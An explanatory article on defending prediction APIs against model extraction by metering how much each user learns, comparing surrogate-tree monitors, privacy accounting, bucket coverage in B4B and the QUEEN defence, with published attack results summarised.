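# Metering how much each user learns about a model instead of counting queries

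## What does it mean to meter information instead of queries?

Many companies sell predictions from machine-learning models they have trained, without giving customers the models' parameters, the learned numbers that determine those predictions. A customer sends an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a paragraph of text, to the company's server, which returns a prediction. The literature calls this channel a prediction interface, or prediction API. The server may return only a label, or it may also return confidence values, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible label. Customers usually pay per query.

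Each answer is also an example of the model's behaviour, and a customer who collects enough examples can train a copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), copying models they had set up in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's services. Model extraction means building such a copy, exact or approximate, from a model's answers. Distillation is the broader technique of training one model on another's outputs, and it is extraction when the owner has not permitted it. A surrogate is a model trained on one user's queries and the answers received. The user may train one as the copy, and the provider may train one to estimate what the user could build.

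Providers commonly limit extraction by capping the number of queries. They can instead meter what the queries reveal. The provider keeps a leakage estimate, a running estimate of how much each user has learned about the model, and sets a leakage budget, the amount a user may learn before limits tighten or access stops. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, knew of no earlier work that estimated an extractor's progress and warned the model's owner.

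### What an extractor wants

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for extracting a model. A thief wants to use the model without paying to develop it. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a private replica to practice another attack on, such as finding inputs that fool the original.

An attacker who steals a model to use it mainly needs task accuracy, the probability that the copy gives the correct label. An attacker who copies a model to prepare other attacks needs fidelity, the probability that the copy gives the same label as the original, including when the original is wrong. A copy can't have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity if the original makes mistakes. If the original labels 95% of inputs correctly, a copy with perfect fidelity is only 95% accurate, and a copy with perfect accuracy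 matches the original on only 95% of inputs. The strictest goal is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original agree on every possible input.

### Why a count misleads

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on the input that ends in "leaves", each with its own answer. On BigML, Tramèr and colleagues extracted a tree for German credit data, with 26 leaves, in 1,150 queries. A tree that predicts how people like their steak, with 193 leaves, took 4,013. Both copies matched their originals on every input tested. A cap of 2,000 queries per user would have stopped the steak attack about halfway but let the credit attack finish. The number of queries also depends on the attacker's method, since a different search procedure needed 1,722 for the same credit tree.

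Simpler models fall much faster. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the input's d features, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Here x is the input, w the list of d weights and β the constant. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitably chosen queries are enough to find them all. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, for their test models. Once the weights and constant are known, further queries reveal nothing more about the model. When the interface returned labels without probabilities, a standard attack on the same kind of model needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many.

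Richer answers reveal more about the model per query. Some services offer counterfactual explanations, which show a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. One such explanation can be enough to recover the full parameter vector of a linear classifier, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). If "smallest" means straight-line distance, the shortest path to the flat decision boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path's direction gives the boundary's orientation and its end point gives the boundary's position.

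Two users can also send the same number of queries to the same model and end up with copies of very different accuracy. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of choosing 9,000 queries to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The resulting copies labelled between 30.5% and 65.7% of test images correctly. The most accurate copy came from randomly drawn in-distribution queries, which resemble the data the model was trained to handle. These queries stood in for an honest customer, which makes the result awkward for anyone designing a meter.

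The number of queries and the information gained differ most when a user repeats a query. A user who sends the same query 4,000 times to a deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same input, gets only one example. If the provider adds random noise to its answers, repeating a query can reveal more. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) send each query many times and average the replies to cancel the noise. Against a spam classifier, 17 repetitions of each query produced a copy that agreed with the original on 69.90% of test inputs, and 36 repetitions raised that to 89.94%.

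A cap also doesn't limit how much the extractor can learn from each query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) formulates the extractor's problem as choosing queries that maximise information about the model within a query budget B. The provider's cap only sets B. Methods for choosing such queries already exist in active learning, the study of how to learn from as few labelled examples as possible. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) points out that any active-learning algorithm that composes its own queries can serve as an extraction attack with the same query requirement. The extraction method *Marich* (2023) is explicitly designed to maximise information leakage.

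### State, update and policy

Proposals for metering information differ considerably in their mathematics but share a design. The provider stores state for each user. After each answer or batch of answers, an update rule revises an estimate of how much the user has learned about the model. A policy then maps that estimate to a limit, ranging from a warning to a refusal.

| Proposal | State stored for each user | Update | Policy |
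|---|---|---|---|
| Kesarwani and colleagues | Past queries and answers, or a compact summary of the regions they span | Retrain a small decision tree, or enlarge the regions | Warn the model's owner above a threshold |
| Yan and colleagues | Past queries and answers, with a running total | Add what the new answer reveals, less its overlap with earlier ones | Add more noise to later answers |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | One number | Add the estimated cost of the new answer | Demand a harder computational puzzle before releasing the answer |

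The update rule can take into account only what the state records. With a full history, the provider can recognise a repeated query and avoid counting it again, but storage and computation grow with use. A single running total needs much less of both, which matters for a service with millions of users, but it doesn't record which queries went into it. The provider therefore can't recognise repeats and may count the same information twice, which is part of the problem with counting queries.

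### Three meanings of "information"

The leakage estimate needs a unit, but the literature uses the same word for three quantities: the number of bits revealed about the model's parameters, the quality of the best copy someone could build from the model's answers, and the loss of privacy of the training data.

Much of this work uses entropy, the basic measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is how much the entropy of one thing falls, on average, when an observer learns another.

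Applied to extraction, mutual information measures how many bits the answers reveal about the parameters, by how much they reduce the user's uncertainty over which model is behind the interface. *Quantifying (Hyper) Parameter Leakage in Machine Learning* (2019) uses mutual information in this way to score attacks by the model attributes they expose. This is the most literal meaning of "information", but it is hard to use as a live meter because the provider would need a probability for every model the user might still consider possible. None of the three proposals in the table computes it.

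Information about the exact model can also be the wrong thing to guard. In many neural networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those going out changes none of the network's answers, so no number of queries can reveal which version the provider has. Jagielski and colleagues also describe small networks that return zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs. In one such network, with 8-bit inputs, that fraction is at most 1 in 65,536, and finding it can take tens of thousands of queries. A copy that always returns zero would agree with the original on more than 99.99% of randomly drawn inputs.

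Methods that train a surrogate measure the quality of the best copy a user could make, which is closer to what a provider fears losing. Kesarwani and colleagues train a decision tree on the answers a user has received and measure how well it sorts a validation set (a sample of labelled examples from the owner) into its classes, as a percentage of what the original tree achieves. They call this percentage "information gain", though it doesn't measure bits of information about the parameters. Methods based on coverage measure the share of the input space, or of the model's internal representation space, that a user's queries have reached. Coverage is an indirect measure of copy quality, since a user who has seen answers from every region can presumably imitate the model in every region.

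Leakage accounts for only part of a good copy's accuracy, however. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the success reported for extraction comes from data the attacker already had. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Dziedzic and colleagues, the MixMatch attack produced a copy with 91.7% accuracy using only 8,000 queries, but it also learned from another 8,000 unlabeled in-distribution images.

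Privacy accounting measures the loss of privacy of the training data, using a unit from differential privacy. A randomised procedure is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if adding or removing one person's record makes no outcome more than e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference. At ε = 0.1 it can change an outcome's probability by about 10%, and at ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7. A smaller ε requires more noise. The bounds for successive answers add up, so a provider can keep a running total. The amount an answer adds to that total is its privacy loss, a bound on how much the answer can reveal about the training data.

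Dziedzic and colleagues estimate leakage using privacy cost (ε), while Yan and colleagues use correlations and entropy. Both measure leakage relative to the training data but use the result to protect the model. Tramèr and colleagues show that keeping the training data private does not necessarily protect the model. Their example is a useless learning algorithm that discards its training data and sets every weight of a logistic regression to zero. The algorithm is perfectly private because no record affects the result, but anyone can still recover all the model's parameters by solving equations.

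The gap appears in measurements too. MixMatch incurred a privacy loss of about 2.8 units per query, the same as the simulated honest customer, but ended with a far better copy. Privacy accounting can also miss other secrets. Dziedzic and colleagues calculate privacy loss using PATE, a framework in which many "teacher" models vote on each answer, and the loss is lower the more they agree. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022) describes an attack that recovers from PATE's answers how the votes split, which the provider never meant to publish. The attack uses queries that have a low privacy loss under PATE's accounting.

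### What the provider can see

The threat model is much the same across this work. The provider holds the original model and usually its training data, and sees every query and answer. It never sees the user's copy and doesn't know whether one exists, what kind of model the user would train, or what other data the user owns. A user trying to copy the model can choose any queries, adapt them to earlier answers, and may know how the defence works.

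A leakage estimate measures how much a user could have learned about the model. Yan and colleagues deliberately estimate the theoretical maximum and assume an opponent as skilled as the provider, because they expect that someone who knows enough about the model will eventually use that knowledge. This is prudent against thieves but harder on a customer who sends 100,000 queries for ordinary business reasons and trains no model, since that customer could also have learned a great deal.

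To set a budget, the provider also needs to know roughly what ordinary use looks like. This is manageable for a model with a single task. For models that turn images into general-purpose representations, *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) argues that almost any query might be legitimate, since the provider cannot anticipate what the customer will do with the output. Finally, the provider must be able to tell users apart to measure what each one learns. Coordinated accounts undermine this, because one operator or group pools the answers from several accounts.

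## Can a provider measure a user's progress by training a copy of its own?

A provider can train a surrogate on a user's queries and answers, then test how good it is. If the provider can imitate its model well using only what the user has seen, the user could probably do the same. Kesarwani and colleagues built the first strategy of their extraction monitor on this idea. Their second strategy measures coverage without training a surrogate.

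### How the monitor scores a user

The monitor runs on the cloud service hosting the model. The model's owner gives it a validation set S and a warning threshold t. As a user u sends queries, the monitor trains a decision tree T_u on those queries and the model's answers. It then passes the items in S through the tree, which groups them by the leaf they reach. If the answers have revealed where the model separates its classes, each group will consist mostly of one class.

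The purer a group is, the lower its entropy. The information gain of a tree T is the entropy of the whole validation set minus the average entropy of the leaves, weighting each leaf by the number of items in it:

IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|S_l| / |S|) × Entropy(S_l)

Here S_l is the group of validation items in leaf l, |S_l| is the size of that group, and the sum runs over all the leaves. The monitor computes the same quantity for the owner's tree, T_O, and expresses the user's gain as a percentage of the owner's:

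extraction status of u = 100 × IG(S, T_u) / IG(S, T_O)

When the status exceeds t, the monitor warns the owner.

Suppose the validation set has 50 items in each of two classes, so its entropy is 1 bit. The user's tree sorts them into two leaves, one with 40 items of the first class and 10 of the second, and the other with 10 and 40. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the tree's information gain is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The owner's tree sorts the same items into leaves of 48/2 and 2/48, each with an entropy of 0.242 bits, so its information gain is 0.758 bits. The user's extraction status is 0.278 / 0.758, or 37%.

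An owner might take 37% to mean that the user is about a third of the way to a copy. But if each leaf predicts its majority class, the user's tree already labels 80 of the 100 items correctly, against 96 for the owner's tree. Some of the difference is reasonable, because random guessing would get 50 right. Counting only the correct labels beyond those 50, the user's tree has 30 and the owner's has 46, which would make the user's progress 65%. The rest of the difference comes from entropy itself, which falls slowly while a leaf is still well mixed and quickly once it is nearly pure. With the same owner's tree, and two leaves of equal size, the status rises like this:

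| Items the user's tree labels correctly, out of 100 | Extraction status |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4% |
| 70 | 16% |
| 80 | 37% |
| 90 | 70% |
| 96 | 100% |

In this example, a 60% threshold would produce no warning until the user's tree labelled 88 items correctly. An owner who mistakes the status for the copy's accuracy will set the threshold too high.

### The tests on BigML

Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four decision trees that Tramèr and colleagues had deployed on BigML for their own extraction experiments.

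| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Pattern | A US state, from tax records | 191,283 | 37 | 51 |
| GSS Survey | A person's level of happiness | 51,020 | 7 | 3 |
| Email Importance | Whether Gmail marks a message as important | 4,709 | 14 | 2 |
| Steak Survey | How a person likes steak cooked | 412 | 12 | 5 |

They simulated two attacks. In the random attack, the attacker sends random inputs from across the input space and trains a decision tree on the answers. The path-finding attack, which Tramèr and colleagues devised, uses the identifier that BigML returned for the leaf that produced each answer. The attacker works out the rules that lead to one leaf by changing an input and noting when the identifier changes, then searches for the next leaf. The monitor had no information about which attack was running.

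The researchers compared the extraction status with the fidelity of the attacker's copy on the owner's test set. Fidelity rose steadily during the path-finding attack. During the random attack it varied between datasets, because random inputs may differ greatly from the owner's training data.

The extraction status differed most clearly from the attacker's fidelity early in the path-finding attack, when it was too high. The path-finding attacker uses each answer only to work out the rules for particular leaves, so its copy can't make predictions for leaves it hasn't reached. The monitor trains a tree on the same answers, and that tree makes predictions for every input. The status came closer to the attacker's fidelity as the number of queries grew.

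The early figure overstated the quality of the copy the attacker had at that moment, but it was a reasonable estimate of what the attacker could have learned, because the attacker could have trained a tree on the same answers. The opposite error is harder to excuse: the monitor's own tree sometimes had lower fidelity than the attacker's copy, so it understated what the attacker had already learned. Kesarwani and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the path-finding queries and the training data.

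The comparison consists of plotted curves, with no overall figure for the error. The authors conclude that their metrics give "approximate information" about what an attacker knows, and the curves support no stronger claim.

### A comparison with a monitor that trains no copy

Yan and colleagues estimate leakage without training a surrogate model. Their program, Monitor, scores each query and its answer by how strongly they correlate with the model's training data, so it needs access to that data. It subtracts the overlap with queries and answers the user already has, then adds the remainder to a running total.

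They compared Monitor with a tree-based monitor of the kind Kesarwani and colleagues proposed. The target was the spam classifier from their repeated-query attack, a logistic regression model with 46 features and therefore 47 unknowns. The attacker sent 47 different queries and repeated the whole set to average out the noise. Both monitors had a warning threshold of 60%.

| Repetitions of each query | Total queries | Copy's agreement with the original | Monitor's estimate | Tree-based estimate |
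|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 799 | 69.90% | 60.74% | 29.47% |
| 36 | 1,692 | 89.94% | 82.38% | 60.04% |

Monitor gave its warning after 799 queries, when the copy agreed with the original on about 70% of test inputs. The tree-based monitor gave its warning 893 queries later, when agreement had reached about 90%. Both monitors' estimates were too low. The tree-based estimates were 40 percentage points too low at the first warning and 30 points too low at the second, while Monitor's were only 8 or 9 points too low.

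Some of this lag may come from using the same 60% threshold on two different scales. If the tree-based figure is an information-gain ratio, it should be well below the copy's agreement with the original, as in the worked example, where a tree that labelled 80% of items correctly had a status of 37%. At 17 repetitions the tree-based estimate was already 29.47%, so a threshold of 29% would have produced a warning by then. A provider could choose such a threshold by running trial attacks against its own model, but it would have to repeat them for each new model, and the threshold would still depend on real attacks resembling the trials.

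The comparison's design also favours Monitor. Yan and colleagues devised both Monitor and the attack used to test it, and the attack works by repeating a small set of queries, which is an unusually hard case for a decision tree.

### Choosing the right kind of surrogate

A decision tree divides the input space by testing one feature at a time. In a spam filter, it might first test how often a message contains the word "free" and then how many capital letters it has. Logistic regression instead weighs all the features together. With two features, its boundary between spam and legitimate mail is a sloping straight line. A tree can only approximate that line with a staircase of horizontal and vertical steps, and placing each step accurately requires examples near it.

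The attack on the spam filter provided very few such examples, because the attacker repeated the same 47 inputs, so the tree could have at most 47 leaves to separate them. Repetition made the answer for each input more reliable, but gave the tree no information about the space between inputs. An attacker who knows that the model is a logistic regression can solve for its unknowns without exploring that space, and needs only accurate answers. If the noise in each reply is independent, averaging 17 replies reduces the typical error by a factor of about 4, and averaging 36 reduces it by a factor of 6. Each round of repetition therefore improved the attacker's whole copy much more than it improved the tree.

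A decision tree was therefore a poor gauge for this model. Kesarwani and colleagues designed their monitor mainly for decision-tree models, where the number of queries an extractor needs varies. They suggest that their techniques would apply more broadly, but the spam result is evidence against that. It is weaker evidence against surrogates in general, because a logistic-regression surrogate fitted to the averaged answers would have repeated the attacker's own calculation and probably followed the copy's progress closely.

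Experiments on extraction also suggest that the surrogate's type matters. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) tested attacks that use counterfactual explanations to copy decision trees and random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. The attacker's surrogate was either a decision tree or a small neural network. Knowing the target's type made it easier to fit a high-fidelity copy, because tree-based models share the same kind of boundary. Also knowing the target's exact training settings did not seem to help further. A provider already knows its own model's type, and it may not need to search for the best settings for its surrogate.

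Even a surrogate of the right type gives only a lower bound on how good a copy the user could build. If the provider's surrogate reaches 80% fidelity, the user's answers are enough to produce a copy at least that good, but a better training method or extra data might produce a better one. For example, a surrogate trained only on queries and answers would badly underestimate the copy made by the MixMatch attack, because the attack also used unlabeled images for training.

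The provider could run MixMatch itself, using its own images in place of the attacker's, but it would have to guess how much data each user owns. If it assumed that every user had plenty, it would overestimate leakage to customers who lack the data to build the copy. The provider could also train several kinds of surrogate and take the best result, but this would require several times as much computation and still cover only the methods the provider has thought of.

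An attacker who knows about the monitor can also try to exploit its weaknesses. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which presents an attack that selects its queries by active learning, speculates that a monitor like this one might detect the attack. It adds that an informed attacker could respond by choosing queries with lower information gain and staying within a limited part of the input space. If the surrogate is a good gauge, this would slow the attack, because queries that improve the surrogate little will also improve the attacker's copy little. The attacker benefits only from queries that improve its own copy more than the provider's surrogate, as the repeated queries to the spam filter did against the tree-based monitor.

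### The validation set

The extraction status also depends on the items used to grade the surrogate. Kesarwani and colleagues ask the owner for a validation set that resembles the training data. If most of the items belong to a few classes, the set has little entropy, and no tree can gain much information by sorting it. If the owner's tree classifies the items badly, the denominator of the extraction status is a poor standard for comparison.

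To check for these problems, the owner trains a decision tree on the validation set S and measures how well this tree sorts the confidential training set, Tr:

Score(S) = IG(Tr, tree trained on S) / Entropy(Tr)

A score near 1 means that the validation set contains nearly all the information a tree needs to separate the classes in the training data, while a score near 0 means that it contains very little. The owner calculates the score before handing over the validation set, so the monitor never needs the training data. The monitor can then use the score to indicate how much the owner should trust its estimates.

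A large tree can score higher than its predictions justify when the validation set is small. In the BigML tests, the validation set was a random sample of the training data, equal to between 5% and 10% of the dataset. For the steak survey, that is only about 21 to 41 records, while the owner's tree has 193 leaves, so a record can easily be alone in its leaf. A leaf with a single record has zero entropy whatever class the tree predicts, because the formula uses the record's true class and ignores the prediction. A tree that put every validation record in a separate leaf would therefore achieve the maximum possible gain even if all its predictions were wrong. A larger validation set reduces the problem.

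The formula also doesn't directly measure fidelity, because it measures how well a tree separates the true classes. Two trees can have the same information gain and still give different answers to many inputs. A provider mainly worried about attackers who want a faithful replica could instead measure how often the surrogate agrees with the original model. This requires no true labels, only running both models on the same inputs, and the resulting percentage is easier to interpret.

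### The cost of retraining

A provider has to update its surrogate as the user sends more queries, and each full retraining uses the whole query history. Suppose it retrained after every one of the 4,013 queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy the steak model. It would process about 8 million examples for this one user, counting an example each time it was used in training. Retraining after every hundredth query would reduce the total to about 82,000, but the warning could then arrive as many as 99 queries late. Kesarwani and colleagues let the owner run the check at fixed times or after a set number of queries.

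They describe the overhead as low, although the 2017 version of their paper gives no running times. They acknowledge that storing every user's queries and maintaining the trees can take a lot of resources when there are many users and queries, and offer the coverage strategy as an alternative that needs fewer. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) argues that other defences that analyse each user's queries are limited in how far they can scale because they have to store query histories.

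Training a surrogate is likely to take much more computation when the provider's model is a neural network. Training a decision tree on a few thousand rows of survey data is quick on an ordinary computer. A surrogate for an image classifier would usually be another neural network, and the provider would need to train or update one for every user it monitored. The provider could save work by continuing to train each user's previous surrogate on new answers, or by training surrogates only for users already flagged by a measure that needs less computation. The second option relies on that measure, because a user it doesn't flag never gets a surrogate.

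### Monitors for neural networks

In 2017 Kesarwani and colleagues planned to extend their work to neural networks, using proxy models that could estimate extraction for any type of original model. The abstract of their 2018 published version reports results for both neural networks and decision trees. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) describes seven later monitoring defences, none of which trains a copy for each user. Most look for unusual queries, such as ones that are too close together or unlike ordinary data. The proof-of-work defence by Dziedzic and colleagues estimates how much each answer reveals, but it uses privacy cost instead of a copy.

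Efficiency seems to be one reason for the change. *FDINet* (2023) argues that earlier detectors may be inefficient at identifying malicious customers because they have to maintain local proxy models, past queries or training examples. It instead measures how far a query distorts the protected network's internal features. *SAME* (2023) also argues against keeping a record of each user's queries. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, and treats poorly reconstructed queries as more suspicious. It combines this signal with one from an auxiliary model. The provider trains extra models for *SAME*, but they help to judge individual queries and do not estimate how good a copy a particular user could build.

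Recent work on language models also tends to examine queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests three query detectors, MMD, PRADA and SEAT. All three classify traffic using only the submitted queries, before the model responds, so they lack the answers a provider would need to train a surrogate.

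## Can a provider measure how much of the input space a user has covered?

A provider can measure coverage instead of training a surrogate for every user. How well coverage reflects what a user has learned depends on the model.

### Boxes in a decision tree

Kesarwani and colleagues designed their second monitoring strategy for decision trees with continuous features. Each leaf of such a tree corresponds to a rectangular box in the input space, because every test on the way to the leaf compares one feature with a cut-off. For each user and leaf, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of every feature among the user's queries that reached that leaf. These values define the smallest box containing those queries, which grows only when a new query falls outside it.

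The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. The monitor adds up the user's boxes for each class, divides by the total volume that the owner's tree assigns to that class, and weights the result by how common the class is:

extraction status = Σ pᵢ × (volume of the user's boxes in class i) / (total volume of class i)

Here pᵢ is the share of the training data that belongs to class i.

Suppose a loan model has two features, both scaled from 0 to 1, and approves every application whose first feature is below 0.5. The "approve" leaf has a volume of 0.5. A user's approved applications run from 0.1 to 0.4 on the first feature and from 0.2 to 0.8 on the second, so the box around them has a volume of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 36% of the class. The user has also sent one application that the model rejected, but a single point has no volume, so it adds nothing to the user's status. If 70% of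 the training data are approvals, that status is 0.7 × 36%, or about 25%.

This calculation is sound for a tree because if two inputs reach the same leaf, so does every input in the box between them. A user who sees leaf identifiers, as on BigML, therefore knows the answer throughout the stored box without sending another query, and the volume is a lower bound on what the user can work out. If the service returns only class labels, the user can't be certain, because two approved applications might come from different leaves with a region of rejections between them.

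Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves to identify, and its decision boundaries can curve in any direction, so knowing its labels at two corners of a box guarantees nothing about its labels inside. For example, the box around two photographs of cats contains, halfway between them, a blend of both pictures, which the network may well label as something else.

On the BigML trees, Kesarwani and colleagues found that this status followed the fidelity of the attacker's copy more closely than their surrogate-based figure did, for both random and path-finding attacks. The evidence again consists of plotted curves. For one of the four datasets, they plotted only the surrogate-based figure because many of the features were categories, which have no length to multiply. The method does save memory, since for a tree with 193 leaves and 12 continuous features, the monitor stores 4,632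 numbers per user however many queries the user sends.

### Why volume misleads with many features

The tax model in those tests has 37 features. If all of them were continuous and a user's queries spanned 80% of each feature's range within some leaf, the user's box would fill 0.8³⁷, or about 0.03%, of that leaf. With two features it would fill 64%, and with ten it would fill 11%.

Nine random queries in a leaf span 80% of each side on average. To cover half of the leaf's volume, a user needs about 6 random queries with two features and about 107 with 37. With many features, the formula therefore understates what the user knows in practice. If a tree tests only six of the 37 features on the way to a leaf, the other 31 don't affect the answer there, but the formula still counts how much of their range the user has covered.

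A worse flaw of the product is that the status is zero if one feature stays constant across a user's queries, because every box then has a side of length zero. An attacker who discovers that the tree ignores some feature could hold it fixed, extract everything else and never trigger a warning. The path-finding attack doesn't exploit this flaw, because it varies the features as it searches. That stretches the boxes in every direction, which probably helps explain why the status followed the attack so well. A provider could repair the formula by counting only the features that the tree tests on the way to each leaf.

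### Buckets in an encoder

Images have far too many input values for this method. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) measures coverage after the model has processed the image. It protects encoders, which are networks that turn each input into a list of numbers called a representation and give similar inputs similar lists. Customers buy representations to train small classifiers of their own. B4B relies on the observation that a customer with one task receives representations from a small part of the representation space, while a thief trying to copy the whole encoder needs them from all over it.

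B4B divides the space using locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts nearby points in the same bucket and distant points in different ones. A common method is to draw 12 random planes through the space and record which side of each plane a representation falls on, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible buckets. A user's coverage is the share of buckets containing at least one representation that the user has received. The provider needs to store one bit per bucket, or 512 bytes per user. Dubiński and colleagues also considered measuring the distance between every pair of representations, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of queries.

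The percentage of buckets that a user's queries fill depends on how many buckets there are. Queries from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, filled all of 256 buckets after about 50,000 queries, but never filled more than 40% of 16,384 buckets. Dubiński and colleagues chose 4,096 buckets, of which ImageNet queries filled about 80% after 100,000 queries. Three ordinary tasks, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), each filled less than 30% after 50,000 queries.

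B4B turns coverage into a penalty by adding random noise to the representations. The noise has standard deviation σ:

σ = λ × (e^(ln(α/λ) × coverage / β) − 1)

The provider chooses a coverage β that it considers too high and the noise α that it wants at that point. The small number λ keeps the curve flat near zero. With the main settings, α = 1, β = 80% and λ = 0.000001, the noise grows roughly tenfold for every 13 percentage points of coverage:

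| Buckets filled | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1.0 |

In the researchers' tests, noise of about 0.5 reduced classifiers to random guessing. The formula reaches that level at 76% coverage. B4B also transforms each user's representations differently, to make it harder for coordinated accounts to pool them.

In the main experiment, the researchers protected SimSiam, an encoder trained on ImageNet. Simulated thieves sent it pictures from either ImageNet or LAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web, and trained a copy of the encoder on the representations they received. The researchers then measured the accuracy of classifiers built on the original encoder and on the stolen copies.

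| User | CIFAR-10, without → with B4B | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 90.4% → 90.2% | 75.5% → 75.0% | 91.2% → 91.7% |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet queries | 65.2% → 35.7% | 63.1% → 19.7% | 88.5% → 70.0% |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet queries | 68.1% → 12.0% | 61.5% → 20.0% | 89.0% → 69.6% |
| Thief, 100,000 LAION queries | 64.9% → 41.0% | 59.0% → 34.4% | 84.5% → 72.9% |

Tying noise to coverage harms honest customers less than constant noise does. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every answer held the thief's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 36.3% after 50,000 queries, about the same as B4B, but it also cut the honest customer's accuracy to 65.1%.

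The LAION result is less favourable to B4B, which penalised two thieves with similar gains very differently. Without the defence, 100,000 LAION queries produced nearly as good a copy as 100,000 ImageNet queries. With it, the LAION thief kept more than three times as much accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the ImageNet thief. Since the noise depends only on coverage, the LAION queries most likely filled fewer buckets for a similar amount of learning.

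The settings don't carry over between encoders, either. For a second encoder, DINO, Dubiński and colleagues had to raise α from 1 to 1,000 because DINO's representations contain much larger numbers, and they set β at 60%. The defence then worked about as well, cutting the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 queries from 75.1% to 19.3%.

### Giving typical queries more weight

B4B counts every bucket equally. In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give more weight to queries that are typical of their class, on the grounds that typical examples teach a copy more. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They ranked the training images by how close each image's internal features were to the centre of its class, then trained classifiers on samples from each quarter of the ranking. Classifiers trained on images near the centres were clearly better than those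 trained on images far from them.

QUEEN protects classifiers that return a full set of confidence values. Before opening the model to users, the provider trains a small network that maps the model's internal features onto a flat plane, where areas are easy to calculate. For each class it finds the centre of the training examples and their average distance from it, d. The circle of radius d around the centre is the class's sensitive region. Each query inside that circle has a single query sensitivity:

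s = ½ × erfc((distance from the centre − d) / d)

The function erfc, the complementary error function, falls smoothly as its input grows. It makes s about 0.92 at the centre of the circle and 0.5 at the edge. The provider then keeps a cumulative query sensitivity for each class:

C = (r² / d²) × Σ s²

The sum runs over the queries the provider has recorded for that class, and r is a small radius the provider chooses in advance. In effect, each query covers a disc of radius r × s, and C is the share of the sensitive region that the user has covered. A repeated query, or any query within r of a recorded one, adds nothing to C. If r is a twentieth of d, a query at the centre adds 0.21% and one at the edge adds 0.06%. A user would reach a threshold of 20% after roughly 100 queries packed around the centre, or 320 near the edge.

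The answer depends on where the query lands:

| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Outside the sensitive region | Altered confidence values, with the same top label |
| Inside, close to a recorded query | True answer |
| Inside, in a new place, with C below the threshold | True answer, and the provider records the query |
| Inside, in a new place, with C above the threshold | Reversed answer |

(The paper's own list of conditions describes the last case as a query that does overlap with earlier ones, which contradicts the procedure it sets out afterwards.)

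A reversed answer is meant to push the thief's copy in the wrong direction during training. The provider trains several shadow models on parts of its data to guess what a half-finished copy would answer, then returns twice that guess minus the model's true answer. Suppose the model is 90% confident that a picture shows a cat and the shadow models average 60%. The true answer would raise the copy's confidence by 30 points, so the provider returns 2 × 60 − 90 = 30%, which lowers it by 30 points. When the result isn't a valid set of probabilities, the provider uses the closest valid one. An honest customer who sends the same picture also gets the reversed answer, "not a cat".

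Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN on four image datasets, against thieves with 50,000 queries. A thief who trained directly on the returned confidence values got a copy no better than random guessing on all four. Other thieves did much better:

| Dataset | Best copy, no defence | Direct copying against QUEEN | Best attack against QUEEN | Protected model's own accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
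| CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 10.0% | 84.2% | 92.7% → 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 1.0% | 58.4% | 76.1% → 74.2% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 80.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 82.4% → 80.7% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 83.6% | 0.4% | 72.4% | 86.8% → 83.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the accuracy of both the best attack's copy and the provider's own model by about 3 percentage points. That attack uses a statistical method called pBayes to estimate the true confidence values from the altered ones. A simpler attack, which discards the confidence values and trains on the top labels, still produced a copy with 81.2% accuracy, compared with 83.8% when the model was undefended. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is limited if an attacker can recover the correct top label.

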